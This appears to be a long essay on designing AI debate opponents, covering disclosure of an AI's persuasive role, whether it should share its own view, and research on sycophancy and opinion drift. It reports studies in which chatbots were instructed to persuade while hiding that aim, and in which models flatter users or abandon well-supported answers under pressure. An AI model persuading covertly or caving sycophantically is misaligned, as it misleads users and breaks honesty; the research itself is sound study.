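Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared an AI label with a fuller disclosure in the week before Article 50 took effect. In their study, 1,500 UK adults each spent two to six rounds talking to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They chose policies on which Hackenburg and colleagues had found fairly large persuasion effects, and reused the most effective instructions from that work, which told the model to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The model, a version of GPT-5.6, was not told what each participant had seen.

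One group saw an ordinary chat window. Another first saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge and couldn't dismiss the card for ten seconds. A banner then stayed on screen during the chat. The last group saw the same card, but it also warned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position the chatbot would argue for, described its method, and quoted some of the instructions. This group's banner repeated the warning.

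| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, in points | Participants who openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 | 7.5% |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 | 15.5% |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, and the sample was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. People didn't need the label, because at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. Those who saw the label rarely missed it, since 98% remembered it, and 30% of those who saw no label thought they remembered one.

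The fuller disclosure cut the persuasion effect by about 6.8 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2). The estimated effect was lower for all 60 policies. Participants who saw this disclosure said they had looked harder for flaws in the arguments, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group with no label, so they hadn't just stopped paying attention. They also found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, though they were not clearly angrier. About a fifth couldn't correctly recall the disclosure afterwards, so the effect on people who took it in was probably larger.

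This is the best evidence so far that people respond to knowing what an AI is trying to do. But the experiment doesn't show that role disclosure alone halves persuasion, because the card also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim. Learning that would probably make people distrust everything the chatbot said. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that they disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so they can't separate their effects. A debate opponent that a user has asked for has no instructions to hide its aim, or at least shouldn't.

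A similar experiment without the line about concealment would settle much of this. The nearest evidence comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand's work on conspiracy theories, where telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no clear difference. Their experiment could easily have missed an effect of five points, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that announcing an intention to persuade reduces the AI's persuasive effect by anywhere from nothing to half.

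The reduction may be smaller still in a requested debate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think disclosure works by giving people information they don't already have, and the user in case A already knows which side the AI will argue, because they chose it. But they may not realise that the AI is defending a narrower claim than the one they asked about, or that it will leave out good replies it could have given. Role disclosure should mostly cover these points.

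The amount of persuasion a disclosure prevents is also a poor measure of its value. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT talked to 2,144 Americans about an economic claim that they believed but most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the other side of politics. The strongest version, which also linked OpenAI's chief executive to a politician from the other party, made ChatGPT 28% less effective at correcting the belief. Participants who saw it wrote more, argued more and were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

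If the economists are right, the warning made people argue harder against the truth. A warning that makes users resist good and bad arguments equally doesn't improve their judgment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't test whether their participants had become better at telling good arguments from bad ones, so we can't treat the fall from 12.6 points to 6.3 as a reduction in error. A debate opponent should give users information that helps them assess particular arguments, such as which facts researchers dispute, and avoid warnings that only make them suspicious.

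### Whether the AI should say what it thinks

After the debate, the user in case A might think that a well-informed AI has examined the question and concluded that animals don't matter. They would then have accepted the AI's *testimony*, meaning its word that something is true, when it had offered only arguments. The AI could correct this by telling them that it thinks animal suffering does matter, or by saying, "I argued that because you asked me to, and you shouldn't assume I believe it." So role disclosure is enough to prevent this mistake without view disclosure.

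The stronger reason for the AI to disclose its view is that the user may sincerely ask for it. A false answer would then be a lie, and constant evasion would make the AI seem less honest than it is. After hearing one side argued as well as possible, a user may also want to know whether the AI, which can see the counterarguments, finds it convincing, just as they might ask a knowledgeable friend. It would be patronising to say that adults can't handle hearing the AI's view.

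The main argument against volunteering a view is that a verdict can persuade people by itself. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, depending on the wording of the question. They then showed each participant one of these answers and a version of the trolley problem in which the participant could divert the trolley or push a large stranger in front of it.

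The advice influenced judgments in both versions. When the choice was whether to push the stranger, it determined which answer the majority gave. Saying that the advice came from a chatbot rather than a "moral advisor" made little difference. 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without any advice, but only 67% thought the other participants would have. Yet the judgments of that 80% also differed depending on which advice they had read, so many participants seem to have mistaken a more or less arbitrary opinion for their own.

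Some caution about the size of the effect is reasonable. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the advice and its source. They had planned this exclusion, but the people who remembered the advice may also be the ones it influenced most. Participants also read the advice before making any judgment, unlike a user who arrives with a settled view and spends an hour defending it.

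The follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), tested whether ChatGPT's advice needs reasons to sway people, and apparently it doesn't. With or without reasons, 70% to 77% of participants favoured the sacrifice when ChatGPT advised making it, compared with 23% to 27% when it advised against it. The researchers suspect that advice of any kind gives people an easy way out of a difficult choice. This should worry anyone designing a debate opponent, because the debate is meant to make the user do the difficult thinking.

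These experiments are old by AI standards. ChatGPT wrote the answers in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and the follow-up took place in May 2023. Current models give much better reasons, so including reasons might make their advice more influential today. The effect of a verdict without reasons depends less on the model's ability than on people's opinion of chatbots, which may have risen or fallen since. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's did, though some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions, were harder to influence. People with a stronger fear of being wrong were more likely to follow the advice, and their trust in AI didn't explain this. A user who asks for a debate opponent because they are anxious about being wrong may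 therefore be especially likely to accept the AI's verdict.

The effect of a verdict also depends on which side it favours. In case A, the model agrees with the user. If it says so, the user may relax and decide that the argument they couldn't answer doesn't need an answer. The same disclosure would put pressure on a user who thinks animal suffering doesn't matter, because the model would have argued against them for an hour and then said that it believed what it was arguing. In case B, the model may have no stable view on whether God exists, and saying so puts no pressure on a user on either side. In case C, the model can openly decline to give a view.

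### What teachers have learned about sharing their views

Schoolteachers also run debates on questions they have opinions about, and they have argued for decades over whether to reveal those opinions. In 1986 the American education researcher Thomas Kelly described four positions a teacher could take: avoid controversial subjects, promote one answer, lead fair discussions without revealing a view, or lead fair discussions and reveal one. Kelly preferred the last, which he called *committed impartiality*.

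Kelly thought students learn from an adult who holds a firm view and still treats the other side fairly. A teacher who claims to have no opinion on abortion is probably not telling the truth, and may give students the idea that intelligent people don't commit themselves. Students who know the teacher's view can also watch for bias and practise disagreeing with someone in authority. Kelly wanted teachers to make disagreeing easier by criticising their own position in front of the class and praising students who argued well against it.

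The usual objection to teachers sharing their opinions is that they have power over students, who can't leave and who want good marks. Some students will adopt the teacher's opinion, or pretend to. Parents may also object to a stranger teaching their children politics.

*The Political Classroom* (2015), by Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, draws on a study of about a thousand students and 35 teachers in three Midwestern states. Some good teachers shared their political views with students, and others withheld them. Most students thought it was fine for a teacher to share a view without pushing it on them. They generally said the teacher's opinion wouldn't sway them, but they were less confident about their classmates. Krügel's participants also thought they were harder to sway than other people, and they underestimated how much they were influenced, so the students' confidence isn't strong evidence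 that teachers' views had no effect.

Hess and McAvoy distinguished deliberate disclosure from "political seepage," in which teachers reveal their views through sarcastic remarks and jokes. They thought seepage was worse, because some students hear that their side is ridiculous but get no argument they can answer. An AI debate opponent can reveal its view in a similar way. If it writes "some people sincerely feel that" before every argument for Christianity, the atheist it is debating will realize that it doesn't believe what it is arguing, even if it never says so. Stating its view openly at the end would be fairer and would leave the arguments intact.

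Kelly's case for disclosure is weaker when applied to AI. A teacher who says "I oppose the death penalty, and here is the best argument against me" shows students how a citizen can live with disagreement. A model doesn't vote and has nothing at stake, so it is less useful as an example. It also talks to far more people than any teacher, though it doesn't grade them and they can leave the conversation. Kelly's advice on how to disclose still applies. An AI that gives its view should also give the best objection to it, and shouldn't treat the user's agreement as a sign of good reasoning.

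### Four times to disclose in case A

**Before the debate.** Role disclosure helps the user most at the start, when they can still use it to judge what they read. It takes a few sentences and doesn't weaken any argument. The case for also giving the model's own view then is much weaker. Nemeth's experiment with devil's advocates doesn't support the worry that knowing the opponent secretly agrees would ruin the exercise, but it gives no reason to think an early view helps either. If the user disagrees with the model's view, hearing it first would add the weight of the model's own judgment to every argument that followed.

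**During the debate.** Repeated caveats interrupt the argument, and users soon skip them. A line at the edge of the screen, such as "Arguing the side you chose", gives the same reminder without interrupting, though users may stop noticing that too. If the user seems to have forgotten that the model is arguing an assigned side, for instance by writing, "I can't believe even you think animals don't matter," the model should remind them in a sentence of its own. It should still mark disputed facts where they appear, because the user may build on them in the next message.

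A little evidence suggests that a disclosure halfway through a session comes too late to change the effect of earlier arguments. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot secretly adapted to signals from participants' bodies, and the researchers told participants about this halfway through the session. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but there was no matching change in how far their attitudes moved. Since everyone learned about it at the same point, the lower ratings could also have come from fatigue or the order of the topics. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that users have discounted an argument because they say they have.

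**After the debate.** A full explanation at the end leaves the debate undisturbed, and many psychology experiments that deceive people rely on one. But such an explanation can fail to correct false beliefs, as Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) showed in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*. In two experiments, with 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told them they had done well or badly, then revealed that the scores had been decided in advance and meant nothing. Although participants understood and accepted this, those given high scores still rated their ability higher than those given low scores did. In the second experiment, people who only watched the session, including the explanation, also kept their false impressions.

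One likely reason is that people explain a result to themselves as soon as they hear it. A student with a high score might recall that friends always confide in her, and she will still remember that after the score is withdrawn. A user in case A may do the same with an argument. After an hour of hearing that moral claims come from agreements, they may have thought of several examples that seem to fit, and they will still have those examples after the AI says it didn't mean what it argued.

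However, the students' scores were random, so any belief that survived was unfounded. An argument about animals, by contrast, may be good even if the AI rejects its conclusion, so a user who still finds it convincing after learning the AI's view hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Belief perseverance is a clearer problem for facts. If the opponent in case C presents a disputed murder rate as settled and takes it back an hour later, the user may keep the conclusions they drew from it.

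In the same research, Ross and colleagues found that participants generally gave up their false beliefs about themselves when the researchers also explained how impressions can outlive the evidence for them. A closing statement should therefore say that the debate was an exercise, identify the weak points of the argument, and explain that the argument may still feel right after the user has forgotten them. This fits Costello's study of conspiracy theories, in which the corrective conversation worked after going through the false claims one by one.

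The AI shouldn't wait for a request before disclosing that it is playing a role, because a user who has lost track of the exercise won't think to ask. Waiting suits the disclosure of its own view much better, because users who would rather work out the answer alone never have to hear a verdict. However, a user may ask for the AI's view to escape the argument when it becomes difficult. The AI can offer to answer once the user has written down their own conclusion and reasons, but if they still want the answer immediately, it should give an honest one or say that it would rather not.

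Another problem with asking the model for its view at the end is that an hour of arguing with the user may have changed its answer. A debate app could avoid this by asking in several fresh conversations beforehand and storing the answers. If they varied, the app should report that instead of choosing one.

For case A, it is probably best for the AI to disclose its role before the debate, keep a small reminder on screen during it, end with a specific statement, and give its own view only if the user asks. No experiment has compared these timings in a requested debate, so this recommendation rests on evidence from rather different situations. It goes further than Anthropic's rule that Claude may add a caveat to a performance, but it adds little to the debate itself.

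### An opening and a closing statement

In case A, the model might open like this:

> I'll argue that animals have no moral claims of their own. That's a bit narrower than "animal suffering doesn't matter", but it's much harder to refute. I'm taking this side because you asked me to, not to give my opinion. I'll leave out the best replies unless you ask for them. I won't make up evidence, and I'll tell you if a fact is disputed. You can stop or ask me a serious question at any point.

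Most of this is new to the user. They learn which claim they will have to answer and what will be missing from the case. They also learn from the promise about evidence which parts they can take more or less at face value, though the model can still make honest mistakes. The model doesn't say that it rejects the conclusion, or hint at it by apologising for what follows.

Suppose the user then argues for an hour and gets stuck on the question of wild animals. The model might close like this:

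> I've stopped arguing for the side you gave me. You didn't find an answer about wild animals, but you could say that their suffering matters and that we often can't reduce it without causing more. I also left out a reply to my main argument. Some philosophers think a fair agreement is one you'd accept without knowing whether you'd turn out to be able to reason, and that agreement might well protect animals. An argument can keep feeling right after you've forgotten what was wrong with it, so it's worth rereading this in a few days. Where do you stand now, and why? I can tell you what I think afterwards if you'd like.

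The replies in this statement depend on the particular debate, so the app couldn't use a standard text for every user. The user may still decide that they fail. If the user does ask for the model's view, the model can say that it thinks animal suffering matters, give its main reason, and name the argument from the debate that it finds hardest to answer.

Case B needs a slightly different ending, because replies to an argument against someone's faith can sound like an attempt to win them back. The model should offer the Christian and the atheist equally strong replies. If it has no settled answer, it should tell both of them. In case C, the model should use its closing statement to revisit any disputed figure it relied on. If it used Ehrlich's estimate, it should mention the National Research Council's review, even if the user never asked.

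## Yielding too easily and disagreeing by reflex

A user who knows what role the AI is playing can still get a bad debate if the AI responds poorly to what they say. Suppose the user in case A answers Carruthers's argument with "That's absurd, animals obviously matter," and the model calls this a powerful objection and backs down, although the user has expressed annoyance and given no reason. This is sycophancy, and it can mislead the user more than ordinary flattery does, because a concession from an opponent looks like evidence that their reply worked.

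### Giving way because the user pushed

Models yield more readily to an argument when a user makes it. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic, then selected questions on which the models disagreed. Each model saw a rival model's answer and reasoning both as a rebuttal in the user's next message and in a side-by-side comparison with its own answer, where it chose the more accurate one.

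Seven of the eight models adopted the rival answer more often when it came as a rebuttal than when the two answers were presented side by side. GPT-4.1 adopted it 36.2% of the time after a rebuttal and 26.5% of the time in the side-by-side comparison. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 65.1% and 40.6%. Some of these changes were improvements, since about half of the original answers were wrong. But even when GPT-4.1 had been right, it switched to a wrong answer after 23.5% of rebuttals and in 13.4% of comparisons.

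On average, models adopted the rival answer 56.1% of the time when the user's rebuttal included full reasoning, and 84.5% of the time when the user gave no reasons and just wrote something like "The answer should be C." A model might assume that such a blunt user knows the correct answer, which would make yielding somewhat more reasonable. Kim and Khashabi also noticed that the models seldom apologised when they switched. They changed or dropped their earlier reasoning to fit the user's answer, so a user in a debate might not notice that the model had abandoned its argument.

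*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 models in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 claims, including moral and religious ones with no agreed answer, such as that God exists and that the death penalty is justified. Claude Opus 4.6 played users who supported, opposed or were undecided about each claim. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues counted a model as sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing with both the supporter and the opponent. The median model did this on 50% of topics when users asked for its opinion, and on 79% when they argued their side without asking.

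The arguer's skill made only a modest difference. When a model had leaned one way with an undecided user, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded it to switch sides in 71% of conversations, and a weaker model, Sabiazinho-4, did so in 59%. Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mirrored users who argued with them on only 24% and 8% of topics, much less than the other models, so this behaviour isn't inevitable. Nobody had told any of these models to take a side, and one clearly told to oppose the user might hold out longer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result from a study of 11 models, which affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases.

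Newer models still give way to pressure from users. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, against a simulated user who sought agreement over five messages. The share of conversations with a sycophantic fault, such as flattery or lopsided weighing of evidence, ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On average, models dropped a well-supported position under pressure alone in about a third of conversations. Where they could, the researchers chose scenarios in which one of the eight, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had already failed, so everyday rates are probably lower.

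Telling the models to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's rate from 27.4% to 3.1%, but it also made models colder. In conversations that tested whether a model acknowledges what users share about themselves, Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A debate opponent needs to avoid both faults. If a Christian mentions a bereavement while defending God's goodness, the opponent should acknowledge the loss without conceding the argument.

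### Disagreeing because the user expects it

A developer who trains a model never to yield may instead produce reverse sycophancy, in which the model disagrees because the user asked for a fight, just as a sycophantic model agrees because the user wants agreement. In both cases, anyone could predict the reply without reading the user's argument, so the reply gives the user no information about whether the argument was good.

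Disagreeing by reflex differs from keeping to an assigned side. The assignment settles which conclusion the opponent defends, but not whether a particular objection succeeds. A user who asks for a defence of the death penalty knows that the opponent will keep defending it, so they learn nothing when it does. They can still learn from how it answers each objection, as long as the answer depends on the objection.

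An opponent with an assigned side keeps it when the user changes their mind, while a reflexive one switches to the side the user has just left, which is one way to tell them apart. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, used GPT-3.5 to build a reflexive bot. Eighty-three participants talked with this bot, which always opposed them, one that always agreed, or one that gave both sides. The topic was whether economic growth helps the environment.

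Of those who faced the opposing bot, 59% changed their stance or became unsure, compared with 31% of those who heard both sides. Many praised the opposing bot's reasoning, but users trusted it less, rating it 4.56 out of 7 against 5.49 for the balanced bot. Three of its 27 users called it pushy or rigid, and two complained that its opinions changed. Song and colleagues attribute the changes to the bot's instructions, which made it switch sides whenever the user did. But one participant complained that "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once", which sounds more like ordinary sycophancy, so the bot may have both disagreed by reflex and yielded too easily. The researchers also cite earlier work in which people felt that debate chatbots were sometimes "arguing for the sake of arguing".

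Other designers have made chatbots deliberately unpleasant. *Antagonistic AI* (2024) includes instructions for a bot that refuses to answer questions and belittles the user, and for a game in which the user must accept the AI's every insult as true. Some people may enjoy or benefit from this, but it isn't debate. The player in the insult game concedes everything, so nobody tests any claim. A debate opponent can be courteous and still concede nothing to a bad argument.

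When a model chooses its own side in a debate, its audience's opinion can influence the choice. In a further experiment from Carro and colleagues' *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models chose which stance to defend in front of a judge. They abandoned their usual stance much more often when the researchers described a judge who leaned the other way. The models had instructions to convince the judge, so this may have been strategy rather than a tendency to please. In either case, a user who names the side prevents the audience's opinion from influencing that choice.

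### Counting concessions

How often an opponent concedes doesn't show how good it is, because conceding is sometimes right. A simple measure is the share of sound rebuttals it concedes, *s*, minus the share of unsound ones it concedes, *u*. Conceding a rebuttal here means admitting that it succeeds and no longer relying on the argument it defeats, which an opponent can do without changing sides.

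The figures in this table are invented to show how the measure works.

| Invented opponent | Sound rebuttals conceded (*s*) | Unsound rebuttals conceded (*u*) | *s* − *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophant | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Contrarian | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Good opponent | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

A test that only penalised caving would rank the contrarian first, and one that only rewarded admitting mistakes would rank the sycophant first. Scoring by the difference between *s* and *u* avoids both errors, because an opponent that ignores the quality of rebuttals scores about zero however often it concedes. With 50 rebuttals of each kind, the good opponent's score would have a margin of error of about 0.15, which is small enough to distinguish it from the other two. The score can't distinguish the sycophant from the contrarian, so anyone using it should also report *s* and *u*.

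Kim and Khashabi calculated the same difference for questions with known answers. Averaged over their eight models, it was 24.6 points when models compared answers side by side, 21.1 when a user gave a fully reasoned rebuttal, and 17.1 when the user just asserted an answer. Models conceded most often to the bare assertion, but they were also least discriminating in that case.

A model can respond much better to a challenge when it has room to reason. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), Lee challenged small open-weight models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When limited to about 70 words, one of them, Qwen3-4B, corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With room for about 750 words, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, so the gap between the two rates grew from 3.9 to 29.6 points. The challenge contained no argument, so the improvement came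 from the model checking its own work. Users may still want short replies they can answer point by point, so a debate app could let the model reason at length and then show only a brief answer.

Lee also worked out when pushback improves accuracy. If a share *a* of the model's answers are right to begin with, its accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*s* − *au*. Yielding therefore does the most harm when the opponent was usually right, and it improves accuracy only when *a* is below *s* / (*s* + *u*). With the invented figures, the sycophant's concessions do more good than harm only if fewer than 51% of its points were right at the start. For the good opponent, the threshold is about 88%.

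Attempts to stop sycophancy can make a model less likely to give up wrong answers as well as right ones. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to make it keep its answers, while requiring it to answer without reasoning first. The rate at which it abandoned right answers fell from 6.1% to zero, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar trade-off in larger models. Claude Opus 5 changed its answer 21% of the time when a user suggested another one, and only 27% of the time when a source described as reliable did. Claude Sonnet 5's figures were 78% and 98%. Instructions against sycophancy made models less responsive to both users and reliable sources.

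These results also show why the difference isn't enough by itself. If the reliable source counts as the sound reason, Sonnet 5 scores 20 points and Opus 5 scores 6. But Sonnet 5 accepts an unsupported suggestion 78% of the time, which few people would want in an opponent. Pulipaka and colleagues found no such trade-off, since all their models updated whenever the user supplied good evidence, but that evidence may have been too obvious to reveal the problem.

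### Who decides what is sound

On a multiple-choice question, a rebuttal counts as sound if it points to the right answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* similarly uses known answers to separate genuine agreement from sycophantic agreement. But there is no agreed answer on the moral status of animals, so someone has to judge the rebuttals directly.

Shapira and colleagues argue that whether a model should change its answer depends on the support it has at the time, not on whether the new answer is correct. This helps with moral questions, because judges can decide whether a rebuttal gives a good reason to reject the claim it answers without settling whether animal suffering matters. People who disagree about animals can still agree that "lions kill too" is a poor defence of factory farming, or that a reply has changed the subject.

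Users are poorly placed to judge their own rebuttals, and a company that has its model judge them risks building the model's view into the test. Another option is to use arguments that have changed real people's minds. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, using a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change it. They took 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't, and asked eight models to play the poster and say whether each reply would change their view.

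The models agreed with the posters only slightly more than chance would predict. Since half the replies had worked, the researchers' error rates can be converted into the measure above. GLM-4.7 accepted 38% of the replies that had worked and 27% of those that hadn't, a difference of 11 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% and 75%, a difference of 9. The two models were about equally bad at telling the replies apart, even though GLM-4.7 rejected most of them and Gemini accepted most. However, replies that change people's minds aren't always sound. The posters were more easily swayed by assertive language, for instance, and may have ignored some excellent replies.

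It would be better for a tester to have people on both sides of an issue rate the same rebuttals, and to keep only those they agree about. In case B, that means asking thoughtful Christians and atheists. The tester could make matching unsound rebuttals by removing the reason from a sound one while keeping its confidence and tone. This method would leave out the hardest rebuttals, on which the two sides disagree. An opponent shouldn't lose marks for conceding or resisting those, but it should tell the user that the point is disputed.

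### When the user wins a point

An opponent that has lost a point can concede it and move to its strongest remaining argument, or it can keep defending the point. Competitive debaters often keep defending it because conceding may lose them the round, and a user training for a tournament may want to practise against that. But most users want to know which of their replies work. They can't learn this from an opponent that keeps defending a point it knows it has lost, and such an opponent usually has to evade in ways that a thoughtful defender of the position wouldn't.

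In case A, suppose the opponent has given Carruthers's answer about babies, which relies on people's attachment to their own children. The user replies that many people feel the same way about their dogs, so rational agents would have to protect dogs too. This is a good rebuttal, because it uses the opponent's own reason. A sycophant would announce that the case against animals had collapsed. A contrarian might dismiss love of dogs as mere sentiment, without explaining why love of babies is different. A good opponent could answer:

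> You're right. If people's attachments are enough to protect babies, they should be enough to protect dogs too, so I can't say that the agreement leaves out all animals. But your point only helps animals that somebody loves, not a pig on a farm that no one will ever visit. If you think the pig's suffering matters too, you need a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings about pigs.

The concession is specific, and the remaining argument is harder for the user to answer. Suppose the user then writes, "I've worked with animals for twenty years, and anyone who has would know you're wrong." That experience is good evidence that animals suffer, but the opponent has never denied that they do. The opponent should say so, ask what the experience shows about moral claims, and hold its position, because this rebuttal, unlike the earlier one, is unsound.

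An opponent shouldn't concede just because it has no immediate answer. It can say it hasn't found a reply and that defenders of the position may have one. It also shouldn't give up the whole debate over one good point. In one of Nogueira and colleagues' transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 argues against a user who wants abortion decriminalised, but by the fourth message it says the user has made a strong case and that it will "stop playing devil's advocate". That user hadn't asked for an opponent. If the user had, the model should have conceded the point and looked for a stronger argument. If it found none, it should have asked whether to stop. A user who wants tournament practice can ask the opponent to wait until after the debate to list the points it lost.

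### Whether arguing a side changes the model's answer

After the debate, the user may ask what the model really thinks, and arguing one side may have changed its answer. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him as a leader. They told it to ignore the essay and give its true perceptions, but its ratings still moved about one standard deviation toward the essay's position, compared with ratings given after an essay on a statistics topic. The shift was larger when they told the model it could choose which essay to write. They took this as a sign of something like a human self.

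In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first experiment but sometimes supplied the essay themselves. The ratings shifted in those cases too. They didn't retest the effect of choice, but their result suggests that one-sided text in the conversation can shift the model's answer whoever wrote it.

A debate contains text from both sides, so it is harder to predict which way the model's answer will move. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and questions about safety for ten rounds. Afterwards, GPT-5 changed its original answer 54.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer 24.9% of the time. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, and each model had heard an opponent as well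 as arguing its own side. In case A, the model's speeches push towards the view that animals don't matter, and the user's replies push the other way.

Models can also drift away from their assigned position during a debate. *To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026) reports on 480 20-round debates between two models about the causes of climate change. Models told to argue for natural causes rated their agreement with human causation at 2.59 out of 6 before the debate and 3.89 after it. Those told to argue for human causation moved the other way, from 5.94 to 5.16. Averaged over all the assigned positions, GPT-6 Luna moved towards human causation by about 1.2 points, because it drifted that way when told to be neutral or to argue for natural causes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's average barely moved or went the other way. The models gave these ratings while still in the role,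 so the ratings don't show how either model would rate the claim outside it. But a model that drifts during a debate could gradually stop being the opponent the user asked for.

Drift matters because a user may treat the model's answer as an independent opinion. In case A, an answer that expresses new doubt about whether animal suffering matters may only reflect the last hour of text. Lehr's experiment suggests that telling the model to disregard the debate doesn't reliably fix this, which is another reason to ask for its view in a new conversation.

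Some changes of position may be justified, because a debate can turn up an argument that the model hadn't properly weighed. To check, the user could paste the best argument from each side into a new conversation, without saying who made which, and ask the model to compare them. This resembles the side-by-side setting in which the models Kim and Khashabi tested were best at telling right answers from wrong ones.

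## How to test whether debating an AI improves judgment

Suppose three people debate case A with the same AI. One gives up the belief that animal suffering matters because they couldn't think of anything to say about wild animals. Another keeps the belief without having followed Carruthers's argument. The third enjoys the hour and gives the app five stars. Perhaps none of them weighs reasons any better than before, but a company could count all three as successes by saying that the app made one person more open-minded, left another's convictions alone and pleased a customer.

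### Why opinions and ratings are poor evidence

A change of mind shows better judgment only if good reasons caused it. On factual questions, researchers can check whether people moved towards the truth, but this can mislead them if the AI argued only for the true side. GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories when arguing for them about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against them, so anyone who had tested only its debunking would have mistaken its persuasiveness for an improvement in people's judgment. Moral questions have no agreed answer to check against. A user who doesn't change their mind may have found a good reply or may not have listened.

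User ratings are easy to collect but are weak evidence of learning. *PolyDebate* (Yin, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate-practice game with an AI opponent, coins, and cards that suggest techniques. Another model rated the opponent's replies 4.0 out of 5, against 3.1 for an ordinary chatbot, mostly because the replies demonstrated the technique on the card. Ten students tried the game and liked it, but the researchers left testing whether students learn from it to future work.

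People are also poor judges of how well they have been thinking. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read conflicting documents about a civic decision and write an essay defending their choice. When people had 30 minutes, those with a chatbot from the start wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents than those who began alone. When they had only 10 minutes, early access to the chatbot improved the essays. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the conditions. A test of judgment therefore has to measure how people perform on a task, preferably without the AI.

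### Five measures and how to game them

King and Kitchener's *Reflective Judgment* (2004) summarises 25 years of research on how people justify beliefs about questions that nobody can settle with certainty. It describes seven stages in three groups. The example remarks in the table come from the University of Michigan's *The Reflective Judgment Stages*.

| Stages | What the person assumes | Typical remark |
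|---|---|---|
| 1–3, pre-reflective | Questions have certain answers, which authorities know or will find | "If it is on the news, it has to be true." |
| 4–5, quasi-reflective | Knowledge is uncertain, and which view to hold depends on the person or the context | "Other theories could be as true as my own" |
| 6–7, reflective | Some conclusions are more reasonable than others on the present evidence, and new evidence can change them | "There are degrees of sureness." |

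To place someone on this scale, a trained interviewer spends about an hour asking about several disputed questions, which originally included how humans came to exist. The interviewer asks how the person knows, whether one view is better than another, and how experts can disagree. Trained raters then score the transcript. In the studies King and Kitchener reviewed, high-school students averaged 3.2, final-year college students 4.0 and advanced doctoral students 5.3. The score depends on how people justify a conclusion, not what they conclude, so a Christian and an atheist can both reach stage 7.

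A cheaper written version, the Reasoning about Current Issues Test, takes 30 to 45 minutes. People rank statements by how closely they resemble their own thinking. Some statements are grammatical but meaningless, and written to sound impressive. If someone picks one, the researchers discard their answers on that problem.

This catches some bluffing, but people can still learn the vocabulary of reflective thinking without getting into the habit of it. In one study, people scored higher when researchers showed them model answers and let them practise. King and Kitchener take this as evidence of what people can do with support. It also means that an AI that keeps using phrases like "the weight of the evidence" could raise scores just by teaching people to repeat them.

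People also move through the stages too slowly for a study to detect the effect of one conversation. Scores changed least in studies lasting three or four months, and the first year of college raised scores on the written test by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). If an hour with a chatbot appeared to raise scores as much, the most likely explanation would be a fault in the test.

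*Argument repertoire* is quicker to measure. Cappella, Price and Nir, in *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality* (2002), defined it as the relevant reasons a person can give for their own opinion and those they think opponents might have. Each reason earns a point. Researchers should report the two counts separately, because a user with six reasons for their own view and none for the other gets the same total as a user with three of each.

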